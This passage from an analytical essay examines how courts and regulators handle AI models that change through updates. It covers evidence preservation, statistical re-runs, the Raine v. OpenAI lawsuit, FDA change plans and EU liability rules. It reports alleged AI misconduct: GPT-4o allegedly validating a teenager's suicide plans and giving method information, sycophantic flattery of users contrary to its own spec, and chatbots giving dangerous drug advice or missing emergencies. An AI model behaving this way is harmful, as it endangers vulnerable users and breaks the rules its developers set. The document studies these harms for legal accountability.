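In US federal courts, a company must keep relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. California courts likewise ask whether a lawsuit was probable, not merely possible. On the day of the conversation, the chain doesn't know that anyone has been hurt. If it routinely deletes chats after 90 days and first hears from the woman's lawyer a year later, the conversation will be gone, and the chain will probably have done nothing wrong by deleting it.

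The chain's position is much worse if she complains from the hospital and it still lets the deletion go ahead. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can order measures to make up for lost electronic evidence if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and it can't be replaced. But the judge can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavorable only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of it, so careless deletion isn't enough.

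Judges can also order a company to stop deleting records. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have erased, including chats users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its obligation to keep new chats ended that September.

These duties fall mainly on the parties. If the woman sues only the chain, the model's provider may not hear about the case until it receives a subpoena, and by then it may have deleted the model. Her lawyer should write to both companies early and ask them to keep the conversation and the model's weights, serving software, system prompt and settings.

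### What happens when a developer retires a model?

Retiring a model stops customers from using it, but the developer may still have the weights and be able to run it for a court. If the developer deletes the weights, the only evidence of the model's behavior is whatever people recorded while it was in service.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons, including research on old models and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. Litigation isn't one of them, but the promise would also help a court. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full new retirement process, according to *An update on our model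 deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs".

Anthropic retires models because the cost of keeping them available to the public grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing them is much cheaper. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which cost about $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. The burden of keeping old weights is therefore tiny under Hand's formula.

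The commitment covers weights and a report on each retired model, but it doesn't mention system prompts, serving software or users' conversations. It also seems to leave out private fine-tunes, such as the clinic's chatbot, because nobody released them publicly. Without the settings, either side could use the weights to support its case, since the clinic's chatbot gave harmful medical answers mostly when its reasoning was off.

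### What does a re-run prove?

Suppose the pharmacy's companies kept everything. An expert runs the March version 100 times on the woman's conversation, up to and including her question. Three of the answers recommend ibuprofen.

The best estimate of the harmful rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) of about 0.6% to 8.5%. If 500 customers a year ask that question in similar circumstances, the chain should expect about 15 dangerous answers a year, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from three to 43. Even three a year would make it hard to dismiss her answer as a fluke.

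The re-run shows roughly how often the March version gives harmful advice, but not what it told her. Because the model chooses its words partly by chance, 97 safe answers and three harmful ones neither rule out her account nor prove it, so she still needs the conversation itself. Without it, the re-run might help the chain, which could point out that the March version gave safe advice 97% of the time.

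Re-runs are more useful for testing whether a precaution would have made a difference. The expert can run the same version with and without, say, a filter for dangerous drug combinations. If the filter never makes a safe answer harmful, then:

*Chance that the filter would have prevented her answer = 1 − (harmful rate with the filter ÷ harmful rate without it)*

If the filter cuts the rate from 3% to 1%, the chance that it would have protected her is about 67%, so she has shown that it probably would have. If it cuts the rate only to 2%, the chance is 33% and she probably loses on this point. To succeed, she has to show that the precaution more than halves the rate. Some US courts reason similarly about toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure more than doubled the plaintiff's risk of disease.

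A hundred runs of each setup would be too few, since a result of three harmful answers against one could easily be luck. With 1,000 runs of each, a result of 30 against 10 would be very hard to explain as luck. The expert should also test the reconstruction on ordinary questions from that week's logs and check whether its answers differ from the recorded ones by more than chance would explain.

This method works for a single question about medicine but is much harder to apply to months of conversation. Each message a person sends depends partly on the last reply, so once the re-run produces a different reply, the person's real next message may no longer fit. An expert can stop the transcript at a chosen point and test what the model does next, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5's hacking attack, but can't reproduce how the person would have responded.

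### Later fixes and earlier versions

Suppose the April version always warns warfarin patients about ibuprofen. The woman would like to tell the jury that the chain fixed the fault within weeks, but Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally stops her. She can't use a later measure that would have made her injury less likely as evidence of negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. Without this rule, companies might put off repairs to avoid creating evidence against themselves. That risk is greater for software updated monthly, since almost every release improves something.

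The rule allows the same evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes it, proving that a precaution was feasible. If the chain's engineer testifies that no chatbot could have caught the combination in March, the woman can probably use the April version as evidence. A well-advised chain would concede that it could have fixed the fault and argue instead that a careful company wouldn't have known about it.

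The rule doesn't exclude evidence that the provider released the safer version before the woman was hurt, for example on 1 March when she was hurt on 20 March, even if the chain didn't switch until April. Most federal courts also apply the rule only to the defendant's own fixes, so if she sues only the chain, she might be able to use an update the provider made after she was hurt. And many courts distinguish a fix from a later test or investigation, so a company's new measurements of its old model may be admissible even when the new model isn't.

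The bar doesn't apply to an earlier, safer version. If the February version had reliably warned customers about ibuprofen, the woman could argue that a safer design was available because the chain had been using it. In many design cases, the plaintiff's expert has to propose an alternative that the defendant never built. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that arguments about alternative designs may fit generative AI poorly, because nobody programs a model's particular answers and developers often can't explain them. With an earlier version, a jury can see that the design worked without needing to know why.

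The chain could answer that the February version was worse in other ways, since updates often break some answers while fixing others. A version that caught warfarin but missed penicillin allergies wouldn't be a safer design overall. The woman's argument is strongest if the chain removed a separate safeguard, such as a filter or a line in the system prompt, that it could have kept while changing everything else.

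### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They filed an amended complaint on 22 October, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). Their claims include negligence and strict liability for a defective product. The details that follow are allegations from the complaint, not court findings.

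According to the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the parents' law firm, Edelson PC, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. The model behind it, GPT-4o, gave him information about suicide methods and validated his plans. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

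The complaint applies a reasonableness standard to both the system and the company. It alleges that "any reasonable system" would have recognized the accumulated evidence as an emergency, suggested help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion. It also alleges that a reasonable company would have kept an earlier rule against such conversations, or built in automatic shutdowns and referrals. That rule is the complaint's main example of a safer design, and the lawyers trace its removal through OpenAI's published guidelines.

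| Date | Guideline on self-harm, as the complaint presents it |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and don't "change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content and comes under "take extra care"; the model still must not encourage or enable it |

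The complaint gives inconsistent dates for the end of the refusal rule. One passage puts it in May 2024, before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, and another in February 2025, two months before he died. The difference matters for causation because the lawyers link the February change to a steep rise in his use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. If the rule ended in May 2024, its removal can't explain why his use rose the following spring. His worsening crisis or some other change to GPT-4o might explain it.

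The scope of the 2022 rule is also debatable. The lawyers read it as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but its definition refers to content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. That would clearly cover help with a method, but less clearly a teenager saying he feels suicidal.

To show that the guideline changes made ChatGPT more dangerous, the parents would also need evidence that OpenAI trained or instructed the model to follow the new guidelines and that its behavior changed as a result. The most direct test would be to run the releases from before and after each change on the same conversations.

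A case like this can easily include evidence about the wrong version. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote that about the sycophantic update it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died. The admission doesn't establish that earlier releases had a milder form of the same fault, though they may well have.

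Stronger evidence comes from OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5, which included test results for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had scored 100% on single questions about self-harm instructions, but it scored 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI's original safety tests relied almost entirely on single questions. If so, the company had tested the model under much easier conditions than the ones in which Adam used it. However, the release that OpenAI retested may not have been the one Adam used, and a score on test conversations doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

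OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the service, whose terms required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent, and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Fortune (2025) had written that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. Both accounts could be accurate, so the full conversations matter more than a count from either side.

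TIME reported that the family's lawyers would have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That is roughly the standard for punitive damages, which the family is also seeking. To prove ordinary negligence, the lawyers need only show that a reasonable company would have known of the risks.

The case is in a California state court, so Rule 407 doesn't govern it. California's Evidence Code has a similar rule against using later fixes to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to risk many more lawsuits by leaving a fault in place just to keep a repair out of evidence. OpenAI released GPT-5 four months after Adam's death and, according to Fortune, believed the new model had made significant progress over GPT-4o on sycophancy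 and emotional reliance. The parents could probably use that improvement to support their strict liability claims but not to prove negligence. This may depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product, which strict product liability requires. National Law Review notes that OpenAI's filings call it "a software-based service".

On 3 February 2026, a judge combined the case with 11 others for joint management and paused them all until a coordination judge took over. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Lawyers for several other families had argued that the cases involved the "same AI product (and even version)". The name GPT-4o stayed the same, but OpenAI changed the model's weights at least twice in late April 2025, when it released and then withdrew the sycophantic update. A finding about the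 model one person used in early April may not apply to the model another person used a few weeks later.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By 1 December 2026 it faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), published the same day, describes OpenAI's legal responsibility as still undecided.

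### What better records can't settle

Good records would largely solve the problem of identifying a replaced version. If the companies had logged the version, prompt, settings and conversation, and kept the model's weights, an expert could measure the old system's behavior years later almost as well as on the day of the conversation, so updates would not prevent a court from judging what the chatbot wrote.

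Access would still be unequal. The companies hold most of the records and can run the old model whenever they like, while an injured customer needs a court order, an expert and the money for thousands of runs. European disclosure rules reduce this imbalance somewhat. Conversations are also harder to keep than weights, because users often most want to delete the conversations that are most likely to matter in court.

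Records also can't establish what a person would have done if the chatbot had answered differently. The pharmacy's customer can testify that she wouldn't have taken the ibuprofen if the chatbot had warned her. A court can't get that testimony from Adam Raine, and re-running GPT-4o couldn't show how he would have reacted to a refusal, a hotline number or a message to his parents.

A jury could not tell from a complete archive of GPT-4o's releases whether it was careless to let the model keep talking to a suicidal teenager. By May 2024, OpenAI had taken two different positions on such conversations. In September 2025, clinicians proposed another approach in an open letter that the complaint cites. They wrote that ChatGPT should immediately say that it isn't human and can't provide the support the person needs, and refer them to someone who can.

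## How do existing laws treat products that change?

Courts usually examine an update after someone has suffered harm. Regulators must decide beforehand whether a company may change a product they have already approved, and lawmakers must decide who pays if the change goes wrong. US medical device rules, the EU's new Product Liability Directive and the EU AI Act each address part of this problem in different ways.

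Suppose a company sells a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and tells them whether they need emergency care. The chatbot runs on another company's general-purpose model. Before an update, the seller tests the old and new versions on 1,000 realistic conversations, 100 of which describe an emergency.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies it sends to the hospital | 95 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
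| Other patients it correctly keeps away | 770 of 900 | 860 of 900 |
| Correct advice overall | 86.5% | 94.8% |

The new version is more accurate because it sends 90 fewer people to the hospital unnecessarily, but it misses 12 emergencies, up from five. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would approve the update.

### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For AI software, that could mean a new application whenever the manufacturer retrains the model. To avoid this, the manufacturer can describe its future updates in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews as part of the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then release any update that follows the plan without another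 application.

Predetermined change control plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and the August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts.

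One hypothetical example in the guidance is software that analyzes photographs of skin lesions to help a doctor diagnose them. The manufacturer has tested it with one camera and wants to add smartphones and tablets later.

The **description of modifications** lists each planned change. In this example, the change would let the software run on any phone or tablet whose camera meets a minimum specification. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer should also explain how often it expects to release updates, whether they will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same ones.

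The **modification protocol** sets out what data the manufacturer will collect, how it will retrain the model, which tests each new version must pass, how it will release the change, and what it will tell users. The manufacturer chooses the passing scores in advance and keeps the test images separate from the training images. For the skin software, results on a new phone must be statistically equivalent to results with the original camera. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and doesn't release the change.

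In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself, then of all the changes together. Supporting more phones, for instance, would let more clinics use the software, but the added phones' cameras might show some skin tones less accurately. The manufacturer has to explain how the tests in the protocol would catch such a problem.

The plan covers two new phones that meet the specification, but not a heat-sensing camera, which would need a new application. A version for patients to use at home would also need one, even if it analyzed the photographs in the same way, because use by patients carries risks that the plan doesn't address.

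A manufacturer also has to follow its protocol exactly. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The company needs a new application, even though the FDA had agreed to the retraining.

### Would a plan catch the chatbot's update?

The example closest to the chatbot is a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient's condition becomes unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer's new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real crises it detects) may not fall more than a set margin below the original device's.

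A similar plan would have stopped the chatbot's update. With a margin of three percentage points, the new version would have had to recognize at least 92% of emergencies, but it recognized only 88%. The company would also have had to prove that any fall was within the margin, which is harder with a small test. By the formula used earlier for the pharmacy's regression tests, it would have needed about 830 emergencies per version, far more than its 100, to have an 80% chance of proving this even if the two versions were equally good.

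The margin should be measured from the original device. If each monthly update could be one point less sensitive than the last, sensitivity could fall 12 points in a year without any update failing. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one.

The law also fixes the benchmark for some competitors. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare theirs with the version from before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become the benchmark only after the FDA clears it in a later application. By contrast, Diamantis's benchmark for AI negligence changes whenever the mix of drivers on the road changes.

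A plan can still fail if it measures the wrong thing. The chatbot's update would pass if the plan required only better overall accuracy. FDA reviewers would probably notice if a plan for an emergency chatbot left out missed emergencies, but a less obvious omission could get through review, much as sycophancy did at OpenAI in 2025.

The guidance also deals with users' reliance on older versions. The FDA recommends that labels state that the device has a change plan, describe the updates already made and summarize how well the current version performs. A similar notice might have prompted the pharmacist in the earlier example to start checking her chatbot's answers again.

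### What the FDA has decided about generative AI

The FDA has not yet decided how to apply these rules to devices built on language models. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes an UpDoc device that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol makes the medical decisions. This design avoids much of the difficulty because updating the model shouldn't change those decisions.

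In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. According to the agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Comments closed on 19 October. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. However, the earlier route from discussion paper to guidance on AI devices took years.

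The paper suggests how the FDA might view the emergency chatbot. The agency would rate risk by how strongly the software directs someone to act and how serious a wrong answer would be. Advice about whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain would rank high, even though the chatbot only provides information. Innolitics explains that adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make the advice less directive. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for doctors, since patients are less able to spot a bad answer.

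Sending too many people for care would count against the chatbot, as would sending too few. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency sees possible safety concerns in both. Counting needless referrals as errors seems right, because they fill emergency rooms and may lead patients to ignore the chatbot. The company could reasonably argue for some trade-off between the two errors, but it would have to report them separately.

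### Liability for updates in the EU

The FDA tries to prevent bad updates. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, entitles people to compensation after a defective product has injured them. It explicitly treats software as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

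A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". This test is objective, like the reasonable-person standard, but it applies to the product, not the manufacturer's conduct. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. If the very purpose of a product is to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to do so.

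Suppose the updated chatbot tells a man with chest pain to rest, and he has a heart attack at home. He can argue that patients are entitled to expect an emergency chatbot to recognize the signs. The company can't defeat his claim just by proving that the update improved the chatbot's average accuracy. But a court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect a chatbot to recognize every emergency, since even the old version missed five in 100. The directive doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

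An older version's better record would help a claimant, but he would also need other evidence, such as medical guidelines or the company's own risk assessment. Under the European Union directive, a product isn't defective solely because a better one, including an update, is already available or appears later. US evidence rules, by contrast, generally exclude evidence of later fixes from a negligence trial but allow evidence of earlier versions.

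The company might also argue that bad advice is not a defective product. In *VI v. Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper defective under the previous directive. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because the software that produces the advice is itself a product, but courts will still have to decide how to distinguish information from software.

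### Who controls the product after release?

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. This defense would be very useful to a company that updates its product every month. The directive removes it when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the product is within the manufacturer's control.

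A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it authorizes or consents to someone else's changes. The chatbot company is therefore responsible for the update it released and for a safety update it failed to release. It would probably also be responsible if the model's developer changed the model without warning, because the company chose to build that model into its product and accepted updates to it.

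The man could also sue the developer as the manufacturer of a defective component. If the developer and the chatbot company are both liable, he can recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide it between themselves. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the chatbot's design or from the chatbot company's instructions.

Under the directive, companies still have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control, including after launch. This defense would fail for the chatbot company because its own test had revealed the extra missed emergencies.

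Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer. If product safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, the directive applies its own. The change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

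The clinic's contractor in the earlier example could meet this test by fine-tuning a model on partly wrong medical answers. But if the contractor used the developer's own fine-tuning service, the developer might have consented to the change and kept control. The developer could then be liable alongside the contractor, who seemed the natural first defendant under negligence law.

### Getting the evidence

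The directive also reduces the gap between injured people's and companies' access to records. Once an injured person has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence clearly, so it might have to summarize its test results instead of delivering millions of lines of logs.

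The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't disclose what it should, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Heart damage after a missed heart attack probably qualifies.

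Another presumption, which seems well suited to AI, applies when proof is excessively difficult because the technology is complex. The court must then presume a defect, causation or both if the injured person shows they are likely. This helps the man with chest pain even if nobody can explain why the update changed the chatbot's answer. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the old rules continue to apply to earlier products. The directive originally said "after 9 December", which would have left products placed on the market on 9 December under neither law. A correction in May 2026 changed the date.

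It's less clear what happens to a chatbot launched before that date and updated afterwards. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, the directive's preamble treats a substantial change made through software like any other modification. A major update could therefore bring an old chatbot under the new rules. It would also restart the ten-year period after which claims normally expire. A minor update probably wouldn't do either.

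Each EU country has until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into its own law. If a country misses the deadline, injured people there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. The national laws should be nearly the same, since countries may make the rules stricter or looser only where the directive allows it. The main exception is the defense for undiscoverable defects, which countries may remove in some circumstances.

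### When does an update need a new assessment?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems before and after they reach the market. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent safety assessment. Providers must show that high-risk systems meet requirements in areas such as risk management, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

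Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documents. The documents must also explain how the system will continue to comply. This is close to the FDA's approach, though the Act doesn't use the same three-part plan.

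If the chatbot company had not planned its update, the increase in missed emergencies would probably require a new assessment. The chatbot's purpose would be the same, but its original risk assessment would no longer be accurate. But the company would have to recognize the need for a new assessment before any outside assessor looked at the new version. A company that checked only overall accuracy might conclude that compliance had improved.

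The planned-change exemption might not help the company. A plan to "improve accuracy" describes a goal, so the company would struggle to argue that it had predetermined a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 88%. If the company wrongly skipped the new assessment, an injured patient might also use that failure to establish a presumption of defect under the Product Liability Directive.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems on its own list of sensitive uses, and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Under either timetable, the rules do not yet apply to a chatbot that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. (Emergency patient triage is on the Act's own list, so the earlier date in each pair could apply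 to some chatbots.)

Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing all their old products at once, but it also gives them a reason to postpone major improvements.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of the modified version and take on duties such as documenting its changes.

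Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the limit is a third of a fixed threshold. For ordinary general-purpose models, the threshold is 10²³ operations, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²². For the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the threshold is 100 times higher.

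The clinic's contractor would come nowhere near either limit. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the contractor fine-tuned a model with nine billion parameters on 6,000 answers of 300 tokens each, it would use:

*6 × 9 billion × 1.8 million ≈ 10¹⁷ operations*

That is less than 1/300,000 of the lower limit. Yet fine-tuning on that scale made one of Kaplan's small models give harmful medical advice. Computing power is a poor guide to how much a model's dispositions have changed, although it is easy to measure.

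The rule makes more sense given its limited purpose, which is to decide who must take on the duties of a model provider. Imposing those duties on every small business that fine-tunes a model would be excessive. The contractor could still be the provider of a high-risk medical system, however much computing power it used. A low-risk product built on the same fine-tuned model might be subject to neither set of duties.

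### What a plan can't cover

A change plan works best when a product has one job and its manufacturer controls every update. The skin software analyzes lesions, so the manufacturer can list the cameras, choose the measurements and test each version. A general-purpose model has no such list, and MedTech Dive reports that the FDA is concerned that generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

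Adding more measurements helps only up to a point. Suppose a developer measured 200 uses of its model before each update, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. About ten uses would appear worse even if nothing had changed, so a rule that blocked every update with a failed test would block nearly all of them. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5%, the developer would have to require much stronger evidence before counting a test as failed. It would then need about 2.6 times as many cases per use to detect the same decline, and it would still learn nothing about the uses it didn't measure.

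The company with the plan also may not be the one that develops the model. Covington explains that the FDA would evaluate the finished medical device, not the foundation model by itself. A chatbot company could have an excellent plan for its own updates and still be unable to apply it if its supplier changed the model overnight without telling it.

The discussion paper asks how device manufacturers should detect and respond to such changes, and mentions contracts and technical controls. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate fixed versions and advance notice of updates. In 2024, it asked the FDA whether a nightly performance test would be enough to catch an unexpected change. Fixed versions are the better protection while they remain available, because a nightly test finds a change only after patients may have used the new model.

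Another idea in the paper is a voluntary file in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information, including any commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file in their applications if the developer agreed. This could make reviews easier, but the FDA acknowledges that developers may have little reason to take part.

Plans also assume that changes come one at a time. The FDA's quality rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, but Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that generative AI may change continuously or drift without any single modification. Lenz also criticizes the paper for not explaining how manufacturers should choose the criteria a device must meet when its outputs vary. Without those criteria, nobody can decide in advance which changes are acceptable.

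The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval if manufacturers monitor their devices more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports the idea because a study before launch covers only one version. Lenz observes that the agency has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

Monitoring could detect the chatbot's decline only after it had missed more emergencies. Suppose 10,000 of its users have an emergency each year, or about 27 a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in missed emergencies from 5% to 12%, the company would need to know the outcome of about 245 emergencies under each version. It could have enough data on the new version in nine days, but in that time the new version would miss about 17 more emergencies than the old one would have. This assumes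 the company learns what happened to every patient, including those who followed the chatbot's advice and stayed home.

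## Should the law judge behavior, a written specification or the update process?

The FDA and the EU let software change but hold it to a fixed standard. An FDA change plan fixes the tests each new version must pass, and the EU's defect test fixes the safety people are entitled to expect. A reasonable-system standard also needs something that stays the same across updates. Courts can judge outputs against outside knowledge where that knowledge settles the right answer, as medicine does for taking warfarin with ibuprofen. In other cases, they could judge a written specification, the developer's conduct, the product's safety features or the approval of a particular version. They could also make the company pay for any harm, however careful it was.

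| What the court looks at | What stays fixed across updates | Main evidence | How harm could continue anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior specification | The developer's written rules, until it rewrites them | The rules in force that day and tests of how well the version followed them | The rules are vague |
| Developer's conduct | The duty to take reasonable care | Test results, release approvals, internal messages | The tests miss the fault |
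| Design features | A list of required safeguards | Code, screens and logs | Users click through the warnings |
| Approval of a version | The approved version | The test report and a record of later changes | The company calls a major change minor |
| Strict liability | The rule about who pays | The injury and its cause | The company treats damages as a running cost |

### A written specification

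A behavior specification is a developer's published document stating how its models are meant to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A court could compare a model's behavior with its developer's specification instead of inventing a benchmark, and the developer could hardly call its own rules unreasonable.

Written specifications change too. OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024 and revised it several times in 2025, and Anthropic replaced its constitution in January 2026. A court could judge a model against the text in force on the day of the injury, but that test would miss any fault in the revisions themselves, because a model that followed a weakened rule would pass. The Raine family's complaint treats OpenAI's changes to its self-harm rules as part of the wrong.

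Models don't follow written rules reliably either. GPT-4o flattered its users in April 2025 although the Model Spec discouraged it. Compliance can also change a lot between versions. In OpenAI's test of difficult mental health conversations, for example, its October 2025 update more than tripled the share of answers that followed company policy.

Courts would probably treat a written specification as evidence of reasonable care, but not as the definition of it. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) examined 107 US decisions that discuss industry standards, many of them about physical products such as ladders and bicycle helmets. Complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and breaking one rarely did by itself. They expect courts to treat AI standards the same way. They found the cases through keyword searches and used ChatGPT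 to help find patterns and draft the analysis, so the survey is a better guide to the arguments courts hear than to how often each argument succeeds.

Courts also treat a company's internal rules as relevant but not binding. A violation that increases the danger can count against the company. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), a Massachusetts case that Hurwitz and Lu cite, a truck with no working backup alarm reversed over a police officer and killed him. The company's own policy required an alarm, and the state's highest court upheld the company's conviction for negligent homicide. Someone harmed by the sycophantic GPT-4o could similarly use the Model Spec as evidence, but would still have to prove the rest of the case.

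A specification published after the injury would have a narrower use. In one case in the survey, a technical standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. In another, the court let an expert rely on a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. A stricter later Model Spec might similarly show that OpenAI could have adopted a safer rule earlier, but not that a careful developer would have known it was needed.

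The greatest danger in making the specification the legal benchmark is that developers would promise less. Suppose one company forbids its chatbot to recommend ibuprofen to someone taking warfarin, and it does so once in 1,000 answers. A rival only tells its chatbot to "use good judgment about medicines", and it makes the same mistake 20 times in 1,000. The first company has clearly broken its rules, while the second can argue that it hasn't, even though its chatbot makes this mistake more often. A court can avoid rewarding the second company by treating a specification as evidence of what a developer knew and thought achievable, while still asking whether the developer took reasonable care.

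### The developer's conduct

The duty to take reasonable care stays the same however often the model changes. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends ordinary negligence, with some changes, as the main basis for holding developers of general-purpose models liable. One reason is that product liability mostly covers products that a company sells or distributes. A model can injure people without being sold, for instance if its developer uses it internally or fails to stop someone from stealing its weights.

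Negligence also suits products that keep changing. In California, a standard jury instruction on defective design tells jurors to consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost. But asking about an alternative design is confusing if the developer's mistake was to release an update after too little testing, or if the model worked as intended but employees ignored signs that someone was misusing it. Ramakrishnan argues that the jury in a negligence case can consider the testing, release and monitoring together.

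The evidence would mostly come from the company's records. Several lawsuits, including the Raine family's, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to launch it a day before Google's Gemini. If the families can prove this, jurors can decide whether OpenAI was careless without understanding the model's weights.

Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, considers judging AI developers more like doctors. In malpractice cases, the customary-care standard limits the jury to asking whether the defendant departed from accepted professional practice. Choi would reserve this standard for occupations that require judgment because the work is an inexact art, carry a serious risk of bad outcomes, and provide a service society cannot do without.

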